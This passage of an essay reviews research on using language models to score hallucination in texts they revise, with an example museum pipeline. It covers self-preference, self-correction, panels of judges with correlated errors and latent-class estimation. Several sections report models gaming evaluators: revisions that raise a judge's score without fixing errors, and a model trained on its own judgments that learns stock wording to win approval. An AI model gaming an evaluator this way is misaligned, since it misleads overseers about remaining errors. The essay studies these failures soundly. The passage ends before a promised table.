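A reviewer that knows the subject does better by rewriting claims than by deleting them. If four fifths of its replacements are true, the error rate falls to 17%, about the same as with deletion, but the text has 83 correct claims instead of 63. Readers can't tell from the score whether they have this reviewer or the one that gets only a third of its replacements right.

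Rewriting may also make the remaining errors harder to find. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested five models as reviewers at the first stage of a pipeline, where the hallucinations were still raw numbers. The models caught between 51.4% and 87.0% of 346 hallucinations. The study projects, from the rate at which detection declined over later stages, that the best model would catch only 60–65% by the fourth stage. If 30% of a text's claims were false at both stages and the reviewer raised no false alarms, that decline alone would lower the score from 26% to about 19%. Although the fourth-stage figure is a projection, it bears directly on the fourth premise and suggests that sensitivity falls as text passes through a pipeline.

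### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. The draft is often another model's text and the revision is the reviewer's own, as in Gosmar and Dahl's pipeline, so any self-preference would improve only the later scores. It would do little harm if it applied equally to both versions, because an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score still ranks outputs correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

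According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could recognize their own text and tended to prefer it. The preference was stronger where recognition was stronger, and further training could strengthen both. These experiments used news summaries, and it is hard to establish that two summaries are equally good.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with math problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks, all with answers a program can check. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, without being told who wrote which. Each model judged every pair in both orders.

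The best models usually had good reason to prefer their own answers. When only one of two answers to a math problem was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 96.57% of the time. Models that were better at a task were generally also better judges of it. This is a reasonable defense of having a strong model score its own revision of a weak model's draft, since the revision may really be more accurate.

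But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still preferred its own 86% of the time in math and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to prefer their own answer more often. These are the cases that matter for a hallucination score, because the score is supposed to reveal the mistakes that remain.

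Qwen may have favored its answers because it believed them, not because they were its own. If it believes a wrong answer, it should prefer that answer whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced each judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own answer.

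On average, this control explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. The remainder varied a lot between tasks. On the knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On a test of truthfulness, about a third of the measured self-preference remained, although other language models supplied the labels for that test.

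Most apparent self-preference is therefore probably poor judgment on difficult questions. That is reassuring for someone choosing between two models, since a judge that is equally bad at judging every model's mistakes doesn't favor its own output. It is less reassuring for the museum, because a reviewer that adds its own errors to the revision and then fails to notice them will lower the hallucination score whether or not it recognizes the text as its own.

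### Accepting its own mistakes

In those experiments, judges chose between two answers, but a hallucination score usually comes from judging one text at a time. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested one-at-a-time judging with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for how often each judge accepted answers and how easy each model's mistakes were to accept.

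All six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher. If a judge accepts half of other models' mistakes, it would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own, so its sensitivity would drop from 50% to between 10% and 30%. In a text with 30 false claims in 100, replacing another model's errors with an equal number of the reviewer's own could lower the score by 6 to 12 points.

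Shared beliefs also seem to explain much of this. When the models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time.

Jin and colleagues also had models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the judge's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% became correct. More rounds of review don't guarantee more corrections, though larger models may do better and medical images are an especially hard case.

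The model caught more mistakes when the researchers replaced the general question of whether an answer was right with a specific visual check. The model first identified a detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer. This check requires an image, just as the museum's reviewer would need the burial register to make a similar one.

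### Revision without outside feedback

The experiments described so far mostly test whether models recognize errors. Others measure accuracy before and after a model revises its own work, which is closer to what the museum wants to know. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again. In a second version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

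The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school math problems and on multiple-choice questions about common sense:

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Stopped when correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without access to the correct answers, review made every result worse. In math, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Earlier studies that used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising prevented these changes, which made self-correction look much more effective than it was.

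Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write a text using a list of words, but only the later instructions stated clearly that it had to use them all. When the first prompt included that requirement, the initial texts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Gosmar and Dahl's experiment has the same weakness.

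These models are old, and the paper's title is too strong as a general claim about current ones. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, asking Gemma for a second answer raised its accuracy on trivia from 75.5% to 79.2%. This gain is modest, but with more than 7,000 questions it is very unlikely to be chance. Gemma still got about a fifth of the questions wrong.

A more accurate model also doesn't necessarily correct a larger share of its mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. One likely reason is that a strong model has few easy errors left to correct. The study also found that detecting errors and correcting them were largely separate abilities. A Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, presumably because solving the problem again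 sometimes produced the right answer. The number of errors a reviewer flags is therefore a poor guide to how much its revision has improved a text.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also miss an error that it has the knowledge to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same mistake in two ways. In one, the user's message claimed that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui then calculated

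blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's ÷ accuracy when it is the user's).

Across 14 open models that weren't trained to reason at length, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's mistakes would recover from only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often capable of correcting it. Tsui attributes the problem to these models' training data, which contained very few examples of a writer noticing and correcting an error, while data for training reasoning models contains many more.

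The obvious remedy is to show the model its text as though someone else had written it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing text in a new session for this reason. The museum already does something similar by having a separate model score the finished page.

But Tsui's results also suggest that this remedy has limited value for real mistakes. The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made naturally when those errors were presented as someone else's. The errors they missed may have reflected gaps in knowledge, which a new session can't fill.

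### Revising until the score improves

Some pipelines use the score to choose which revision to keep. In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a model translated a text, criticized its translation and revised it over ten rounds. It kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher, so the score of the kept version could never fall.

GPT-4's and Gemini's scores for their own translations rose steadily as they revised them. Scores from a separate program, which compared the translations with human reference translations, showed no real improvement, and neither did a graduate student's annotations of a sample. In one example, the correct translation was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4's first translation described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human annotator gave it −11, where 0 is perfect. After two revisions,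 the translation read "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 scored this version 0, but the human score was still −11.

The revisions did make the text more fluent. This could easily mislead a reviewer with no reference, since fluent text looks more reliable. Xu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the problem.

Choosing the lowest-scoring of several revisions can lower the reported score even without bias. Suppose the museum generates ten revisions with the same number of errors, and their scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest score will be about 4.6 points below the average. The museum could publish that version and report an improvement that came entirely from luck. Scoring the chosen version again would remove this effect if the second score varied independently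 of the first, but not if the reviewer repeated the same mistakes.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a model's scores with those of a larger group of people, starting from 23 human-written college application essays. GPT-3.5 was both judge and author. In each of five rounds, it scored each essay from 1 to 10, gave feedback and rewrote the essay. People with a background in the humanities then graded the essays using the same instructions, without knowing which round each came from.

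The judge's scores rose well above the human scores and then leveled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, which both the judge and the human raters rated as continuing to improve. The human raters found that depth, detail and style either stopped improving after one revision or got worse.

A second GPT-3.5 judge graded each essay separately, without the earlier drafts and feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Both judges were the same model as the author, so this suggests that self-preference wasn't the main cause. The gap was largest when the author and judge saw the same history, and was no longer statistically significant when one saw more rounds than the other. It was also smaller with GPT-4. The experiment measured essay quality, not factual accuracy, but it supports a simple precaution: the museum should score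 each version in a fresh session, without telling the model which one came last.

### Training against an evaluator

Pan and colleagues call this "reward hacking", which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The term comes mainly from reinforcement learning, where a program adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used this method to train a small Qwen model on school math problems without giving it the correct answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and gave a larger reward the more likely it was to answer "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model being trained.

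At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching that of a model trained with the correct answers. An LLM's judgment of its own work can therefore produce large, real gains, at least in math, where a model can check each step.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued training for much longer. The reward kept rising, so the model appeared to be improving, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became repetitive and unrelated to the problems, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The model had learned wording that made the evaluator output "yes". Averaging the rewards from four evaluators made training smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

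Giving the evaluator, in its prompt, the correct answers to a small random share of the problems helped much more. With answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The model writing the solutions didn't see which problems these were. Persuasive wording presumably stopped being a reliable strategy because it failed whenever the evaluator could compare the result with the correct answer.

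A pipeline that only revises text has far less opportunity to find such tricks, because it doesn't retrain the model over thousands of attempts. But Wahi argues that the amount of optimization isn't a reliable guide to the risk, since a small change is enough if the evaluator has a weakness close to the original text. In one case Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, though the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

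The museum could use the same remedy by having its volunteer check a random sample of claims against the archive and giving the answers to the scoring model, but not to the models that revise the page. A 1% sample may be too small. Each math problem had a single numerical answer, and training repeated the same kind of task many times, whereas a page about Renn has a few dozen different facts. Knowing the correct year of death would stop the scoring model from approving 1898, but it wouldn't help the model check the claim about the viaduct.

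## Agreement among several reviewers as a substitute for known answers

Checking even a sample of claims takes a volunteer and an archive. A museum with neither could have more models review the text. Companies train their models differently and on partly different data, so one model may have learned that Renn died in 1898 and another that she died in 1899. If the models' mistakes differ, most reviewers should flag a false claim that one of them misses, and the museum could use the majority verdict in place of a known answer. Nine models cost much less than an archivist, and a story is similarly more credible when several people who haven't spoken to each other tell it.

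The museum could treat the majority verdict on each claim as correct. Or it could use the pattern of agreement to estimate how often each reviewer is wrong, without deciding whether each claim is true. It could then use the reviewers' error rates to convert a hallucination score into an estimate of the share of claims that are false.

### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority votes is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to judges who answer yes-or-no questions, are each right more than half the time, and err independently. The larger the panel, the more likely its majority is to be right, and the probability approaches certainty. With three judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

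0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

With nine such judges, the majority is right 90% of the time.

The theorem also implies that when each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of nine judges has a 40% chance of being right, the majority has only a 27% chance. This could easily happen with the year of Renn's death, since other websites have copied the obituary. Adding models would then make the museum more confident in the wrong date.

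The independence condition requires that nothing besides the truth of a claim makes reviewers more likely to agree on it. Good reviewers can meet this condition and still agree on most claims. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of veterinary blood tests, explains that once you know whether an animal has the disease, the result of one test shouldn't change what you expect from the other. For reviewers, this means that if the first misses a false claim, the second is no more likely to miss it than any other false claim.

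### Nine judges with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far the judges on real panels are from being independent. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the main dataset, MNLI, each item is a pair of sentences, and the judge decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

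Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that both err on exactly the same items. The average on MNLI was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would carry the same information:

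effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c),

where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation. For this panel, it is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ c, so even a hundred judges with the same average correlation would count for fewer than 2.6.

The table shows the percentage of items each method got right. The prediction for independent judges uses each judge's error rates and allows for some items being harder than others.

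| Dataset | Panel majority | Best single judge | Predicted if independent | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.48 |

Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If judges with the same accuracy had made their errors independently, their unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

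Using different companies' models made little difference. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

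Comparing the panel with its best member is a little unfair, because nobody can identify the best member without the correct answers. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. This helps a museum that doesn't know which model to trust, though a panel of independent judges would have gained more than 26 points.

The task was also textual inference rather than fact-checking, so the judges had both sentences in front of them and didn't need specialist knowledge. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. If the most common human answer is debatable, nine models that reasonably prefer another answer will all count as wrong. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

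### Shared mistakes about facts

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a factual question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. It used two public collections of models' answers to exam-style multiple-choice questions.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
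| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement, because one wrong option may be especially tempting. But the reason for a shared error hardly matters in a review, since a reviewer that chooses the same wrong option as the writer will pass the mistake.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because they would make good models look wrong in the same way. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

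They also tested using one model as a judge, with its own answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were mistaken. On its own, this pattern would understate the improvement when a strong model revises a weak model's draft. But some judges also overrated models from their own company by a wide margin, so a revision by one of those models could look better than it is.

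Newer models still seem to make many of the same errors as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that chose the better of two responses. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two prompts each. Their average error correlation was 0.206, so together they gave only as much information as 3.51 independent judges. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate, averaging about 92%, but their error correlation was 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about one point better than the average member.

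A panel with a higher effective number isn't necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones, the effective number rose to 3.83, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models. In a simulation where some judges failed together on up to 20% of the items, the effective number appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0 even as the panel's strongest majorities became less reliable. The other judges were presumably right on many of those items, which would have lowered the average correlation.

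Shared errors also distort significance tests. If ten reviewers each judge the same 100 claims, there are 1,000 votes but only 100 claims, and treating every vote as a separate observation exaggerates the evidence. Hossain and colleagues simulated comparisons of good and bad responses. In up to 28% of them, the difference was significant when they counted votes but not when they counted items.

### A case where agreement worked well

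In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon checked labels on product listings with a panel of 21 judges, made up of seven models with three prompts each. Each judge classified a stated attribute, such as "color: silver", as correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the product's text. The majority verdict matched the final labels on 95.0% of 12,726 products, and no single judge did better. An expert who audited 100 unanimous verdicts overturned none of them.

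This panel was useful even though its effective number of independent judges was only about 2.6, so shared errors don't prevent a panel from being useful. The judges compared an attribute with text they were given, which is much easier than judging a biography from memory. When most judges are right on nearly every item, the judges don't need to be very independent.

However, the 95.0% figure is partly circular. A program had already labeled each product, and when the majority agreed with that label, it became final without human review. Experts decided only the 1,416 cases where the majority and the program disagreed, and the published counts imply that the majority was right in 786 (56%) of them. Scarinci and colleagues also audited 400 of the labels on which the majority and the program agreed. Allowing for the errors in that sample lowers the majority's overall accuracy to about 93%.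 That is still a good result, but the evidence for it comes from the expert's audit, since the judges' agreement couldn't have provided it.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test without a perfect test to compare it with. They use latent-class analysis, which estimates the error rates of several tests from how often their results agree. The two classes, diseased and healthy, are called latent because nobody directly observes which one a patient belongs to. The same method can be applied to LLM reviewers by treating claims as patients, false claims as diseased patients, and reviewers as tests.

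Using agreement among reviewers in place of known answers first requires enough observations. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) gives the basic rule that each unknown quantity requires at least one independent observation. For each version of the text, one reviewer provides one observation, the share of claims it flags. Two reviewers provide three: the shares flagged by both, by only the first and by only the second. The share that neither flags follows from these. Three reviewers provide seven observations.

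| Design | Observations | Unknowns |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer, one version | 1 | 3 |
| One reviewer, two versions, constant error rates | 2 | 4 |
| Two reviewers, two versions, constant error rates | 6 | 6 |
| Two reviewers, three versions, constant error rates | 9 | 7 |
| Three reviewers, one version | 7 | 7 |

The unknowns are the true error rate of each version and the sensitivity and specificity of each reviewer. With one reviewer, the museum can't solve for these unknowns even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same. All the designs with two or three reviewers assume that the reviewers err independently.

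Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests from their results in two populations, without knowing who has the disease. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in an earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

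### Why drafts and revisions don't fit the two-population method

A museum could apply this method by treating the draft and the final text as the two populations and having two reviewers judge both. But the method requires each reviewer to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, which is the fourth premise.

Imagine that 30% of the claims are false in both versions, so the review achieved nothing overall. Two independent reviewers each catch 60% of the false claims in the draft but only 50% of those in the final text, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. Solving Hui and Walter's equations for this case gives the following:

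| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity, draft | 60% | 93% |
| Sensitivity, final text | 50% | 93% |
| Specificity, both versions | 90% | 83% |
| True error rate, draft | 30% | 10.3% |
| True error rate, final text | 30% | 6.3% |

The museum would conclude that its reviewers were excellent and that it had removed more than a third of the errors. The estimates reproduce the reviewers' verdicts exactly, so the museum would see no sign of a problem in the data.

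The method also needs the two populations to have different rates of disease. If the rates are the same and the tests' error rates are constant, the equations have infinitely many solutions. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly even when the rates are merely similar. The method therefore works for the museum only if the review changed the true error rate, which is what the museum is trying to find out.

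Even when every condition holds, there are two solutions. A reviewer with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 22% of claims when 20% are false, and so does a reviewer with 10% sensitivity and 30% specificity when 80% are false. Hui and Walter choose one solution by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. That assumption is usually safe for a medical test in regular use, but for an LLM reviewer of obscure facts it amounts to assuming the third premise.

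A third version would help a little. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, a study of coronavirus tests, used two tests in three groups of people, which gave nine observations for seven unknowns. The museum's pipeline also has three stages. The two extra observations could in principle allow for some correlation between the reviewers, but each reviewer's error rates would still have to be the same at every stage.

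### Three reviewers and a shared belief

With three independent reviewers, the museum could analyze the draft and the final text separately, so the reviewers' error rates would be free to change. The usual method for three or more judges is one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979:

1. Take the majority verdict on each claim as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each reviewer's error rates against those answers.
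3. Work out how likely each claim is to be false, giving more weight to reviewers with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

One method gives a reviewer less influence if it often disagrees with the others, which makes sense when the reviewer who disagrees is usually wrong. But if two reviewers have learned the wrong year, 1898, and the third has learned the correct one, 1899, the third will seem less reliable. Kohli found that on MNLI the method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote.

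For estimating an error rate, the more serious problem is errors that every reviewer believes. This example has 1,000 claims in a draft and three reviewers who treat a shared false belief exactly like a true claim:

| | True claims | False, reviewers can detect | False, reviewers believe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims | 700 | 150 | 150 |
| Chance that each reviewer flags a claim | 10% | 80% | 10% |

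The method sorts the claims into 150 that the reviewers usually flag and 850 that they rarely flag. It therefore estimates that the error rate is 15% and that the reviewers have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The true error rate is 30%, and the reviewers' true sensitivity is 45%. If the review then corrects 120 of the errors that the reviewers usually flag but adds 120 new ones that they rarely flag, the estimate falls from 15% to 3% while the true error rate stays at 30%.

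More reviewers with the same beliefs would give the same answer. Lewis and Torgerson describe models that allow for correlated tests, but each added term uses up an observation, so the museum would need more reviewers or more versions. But the extra terms wouldn't resolve this case, because the verdicts fit a text with 15% errors and good reviewers just as well as a text with 30% errors and reviewers who share a blind spot.

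Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume that tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, err independently. Two language models that have both read the obituary don't have unrelated bases. A human reviewer, or any reviewer with access to the burial register, would be closer to an independent test.

### FEWL and weighting models by expertise

A panel might do better if it gave more weight to the models that know the subject. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers*, proposed a way to do this without correct answers, called FEWL (Factualness Evaluations via Weighting LLMs). They reasoned that it is hard to know whether a model's answer is right but easier to produce answers that are wrong. To score an answer to a question, FEWL works as follows:

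1. Several reference models answer the question.
2. A model writes deliberately wrong answers, such as "Watermelon seeds are poisonous", and a corrected version of each.
3. Each reference model gets an expertise weight. The weight is higher if its answer resembles a corrected version more than a wrong one.
4. FEWL measures how similar the answer under test is to each reference model's answer and multiplies the similarity by that model's weight.
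5. It subtracts a "laziness penalty" if the answer also resembles what the reference models give for similar questions. A model that names red, green and blue as the primary colors for both paint and screens probably doesn't know much about paint.

A higher FEWL score should mean less hallucination, the reverse of the museum's score. Wei and colleagues tested the method on 940 questions from a dataset called CHALE, which has a correct and a hallucinated answer for each. The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher, where guessing would give 50%:

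| Method | GPT-3.5 as reference | GPT-4 as reference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Similarity to a single answer | 62.9% | 65.9% |
| FEWL with equal weights | 66.9% | 69.9% |
| FEWL | 70.4% | 73.2% |
| FEWL with weights based on correct answers | 70.5% | 73.5% |

The expertise weights clearly help, and they do nearly as well as weights calculated from the correct answers. But on more than a quarter of the questions, the hallucinated answer still scored at least as high as the correct one. The test also used several answers from one reference model, to save time, instead of answers from several models, so it doesn't show how much agreement between different models helps. On another dataset, HaluEval, FEWL was right 98.2% of the time, but comparing with a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 94.3% of the time.

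Wei and colleagues also prove that, on average, FEWL gives its highest score to the model that would have scored highest against correct answers. The proof assumes that each reference model is equally expert on every question, although the method exists because expertise varies between questions. They defend this assumption for questions within a narrow field. The proof also assumes that all the models draw on the same set of possible answers, and that a reference model's answer and the answer under test are independent once you know the best model's answer.

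The independence assumption fails if the reference model and the model under test have both learned the wrong year, 1898. The expertise weights could make this worse. A model that has learned 1898 might offer 1899 as a deliberately wrong answer, and FEWL would then reduce the weight of any reference model that answered correctly. The guarantee also covers only which model scores highest, so even if its assumptions held, the museum couldn't use it to find out how many errors its final page contains.

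Wei and colleagues acknowledge that at least one reference model needs some expertise on the question. If none has any, they write, "the problem is perhaps unsolvable".

### Bounds on a reviewer's error rates

The museum might not need exact error rates if it could set limits on them. Solving the score equation for the true error rate gives

true error rate = (score − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate),

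where the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. In the earlier example, the score fell from 30% to 15%. If the museum knew that sensitivity was between 70% and 90% at both stages and the false-alarm rate between 5% and 10%, the true error rate would have to be between 25% and 38% for the drafts and between 6% and 15% for the final pages. These ranges don't overlap, so the text must have improved, even if the reviewer's error rates changed within those limits.

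If the final pages scored 27%, their range would be 21% to 34%, which overlaps with the range for the drafts. The ranges would also overlap at a score of 15% if the reviewer might catch only 30% of the false claims in the final pages, because the true error rate of those pages could then be as high as 40%.

Justifying the limits is the hard part. A museum might take them from the developer's published test results, but Lewis and Torgerson advise considerable caution with manufacturers' figures for diagnostic tests. They also describe Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior estimates of a test's accuracy and can give an answer even with one test and one population. However, the answer is largely a guess if the priors are guesses.

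*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* calculates a range for each of the judge's error rates from how often the judge is right on a small sample labeled by people. It then looks for the failure rate that best fits both this sample and a much larger set of texts that only the judge has seen, while keeping the error rates within those ranges. If people had identified 20 false claims and the judge had flagged 14 of them, its sensitivity would have to stay between roughly 57% and 79%.

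These are 75% ranges, so the true value can fall outside them fairly often. The researchers accept some bias in exchange for estimates that vary less from sample to sample. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped the texts by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

The method makes a small number of labels more useful but doesn't replace them. It assumes that the labeled texts and the texts scored only by the judge come from the same model. The museum would therefore need separate labeled samples of the drafts and the final pages, because limits based on the drafts might not hold after review.

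## What human-verified labels show, and how reliable they are

Human labels can correct a model's score only if the labels are right. Gosmar and Dahl compared a hallucination score with human labels in their 2026 follow-up, revised in August of that year.

### The follow-up pipeline

The writer, both reviewers and the evaluator ran on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. As before, the writer had instructions to sound confident and avoid disclaimers, and the reviewers replaced unsupported claims with cautious wording. Of the 310 prompts, 217 concerned real subjects on which the evidence is uncertain, such as the long-term side effects of new therapies. The other 93 asked for text about something invented, such as a 2017 Geneva Protocol that legalized predictive sentencing worldwide.

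The evaluator rated each text from 0 to 1 on the four indicators of the original score. The combined score can range from −0.167 to 0.167. Its average fell by 0.0202, or 6.1% of that range, between the drafts and the final texts. Nearly all of the fall came from the first review. Contextualization accounted for 83.5% of it and claim density for 2.6%.

Gosmar and Dahl report two faults in the evaluator. For 27 prompts it returned the wrong indicators, and the data contain fixed substitute values instead. Its standing instructions also described how each stage should perform on a fifth indicator, which measures how much of its reasoning a text shows. The texts had stage labels, so these expectations may have influenced the other ratings.

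The final answers averaged 45 words, while the drafts apparently averaged about 308. Gosmar and Dahl didn't measure how much correct content the reviewers removed, so the second premise is untested for this pipeline.

### What the annotators found

Three annotators labeled the final text for each of the 93 prompts about invented things. They saw the invented claim and the response, in random order, but not the scores or the stage. Their instructions stated that the claim was invented and asked whether the response treated it as true:

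- 0: The response says that the invented item doesn't exist.
- 1: It says that it can't verify the item.
- 2: It discusses the topic but says nothing about the item.
- 3: It treats the item as real, with caution.
- 4: It treats the item as real, without caution.

A response that used "reportedly" or "according to" got a 3. The caution rule would have accepted it.

By majority vote, 10 of the 93 responses (10.8%) still presented the invented item as real, and the published averages imply that all ten did so with cautious wording. Another 56 denied that the item existed or said they couldn't verify it. The remaining 27 (29.0%) didn't mention the item. If a reader asks for a fact sheet on a medical trial that never took place and gets a paragraph about gene editing, the paragraph may contain nothing false, but the reader can still believe the trial happened.

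The 95% interval for the 10.8% figure, 5.9% to 18.7%, is probably too narrow. It treats the responses as independent, but the prompts combined only 16 invented claims with six templates, and the pipeline reused stored answers to similar prompts for nearly half of its model calls.

The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would predict. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.667. One annotator judged that 6.5% of the responses treated the invention as real, and another judged that 19.4% did. Changing one rule would have raised alpha to 0.683 and lowered the majority figure to 6.5%, but Gosmar and Dahl declined to change a rule after seeing where the annotators disagreed. They also acknowledge that the annotators weren't fully independent of them.

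The biggest limitation is that nobody labeled the drafts, so the study shows how many final texts still treated the inventions as real but not how much review reduced that number. Review helped a great deal if 80% of the drafts had this problem, but hardly at all if 12% did.

### The same texts under other judges

Contextualization scores did track the human labels. The original evaluator's average score was 0.947 for responses that denied the item existed, 0.908 for those that couldn't verify it, 0.740 for those that didn't mention it and 0.495 for those that treated it as real.

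Gosmar and Dahl then had Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 rescore all 930 texts. The new instructions defined each indicator but left out whether a high value was good. Each judge saw one text at a time and wasn't given its stage. The table's first column of figures gives the rank correlation between contextualization and the human labels on the 93 final texts, where −1 would be a perfect match. The other columns give the average change from draft to final text across all 310 prompts.

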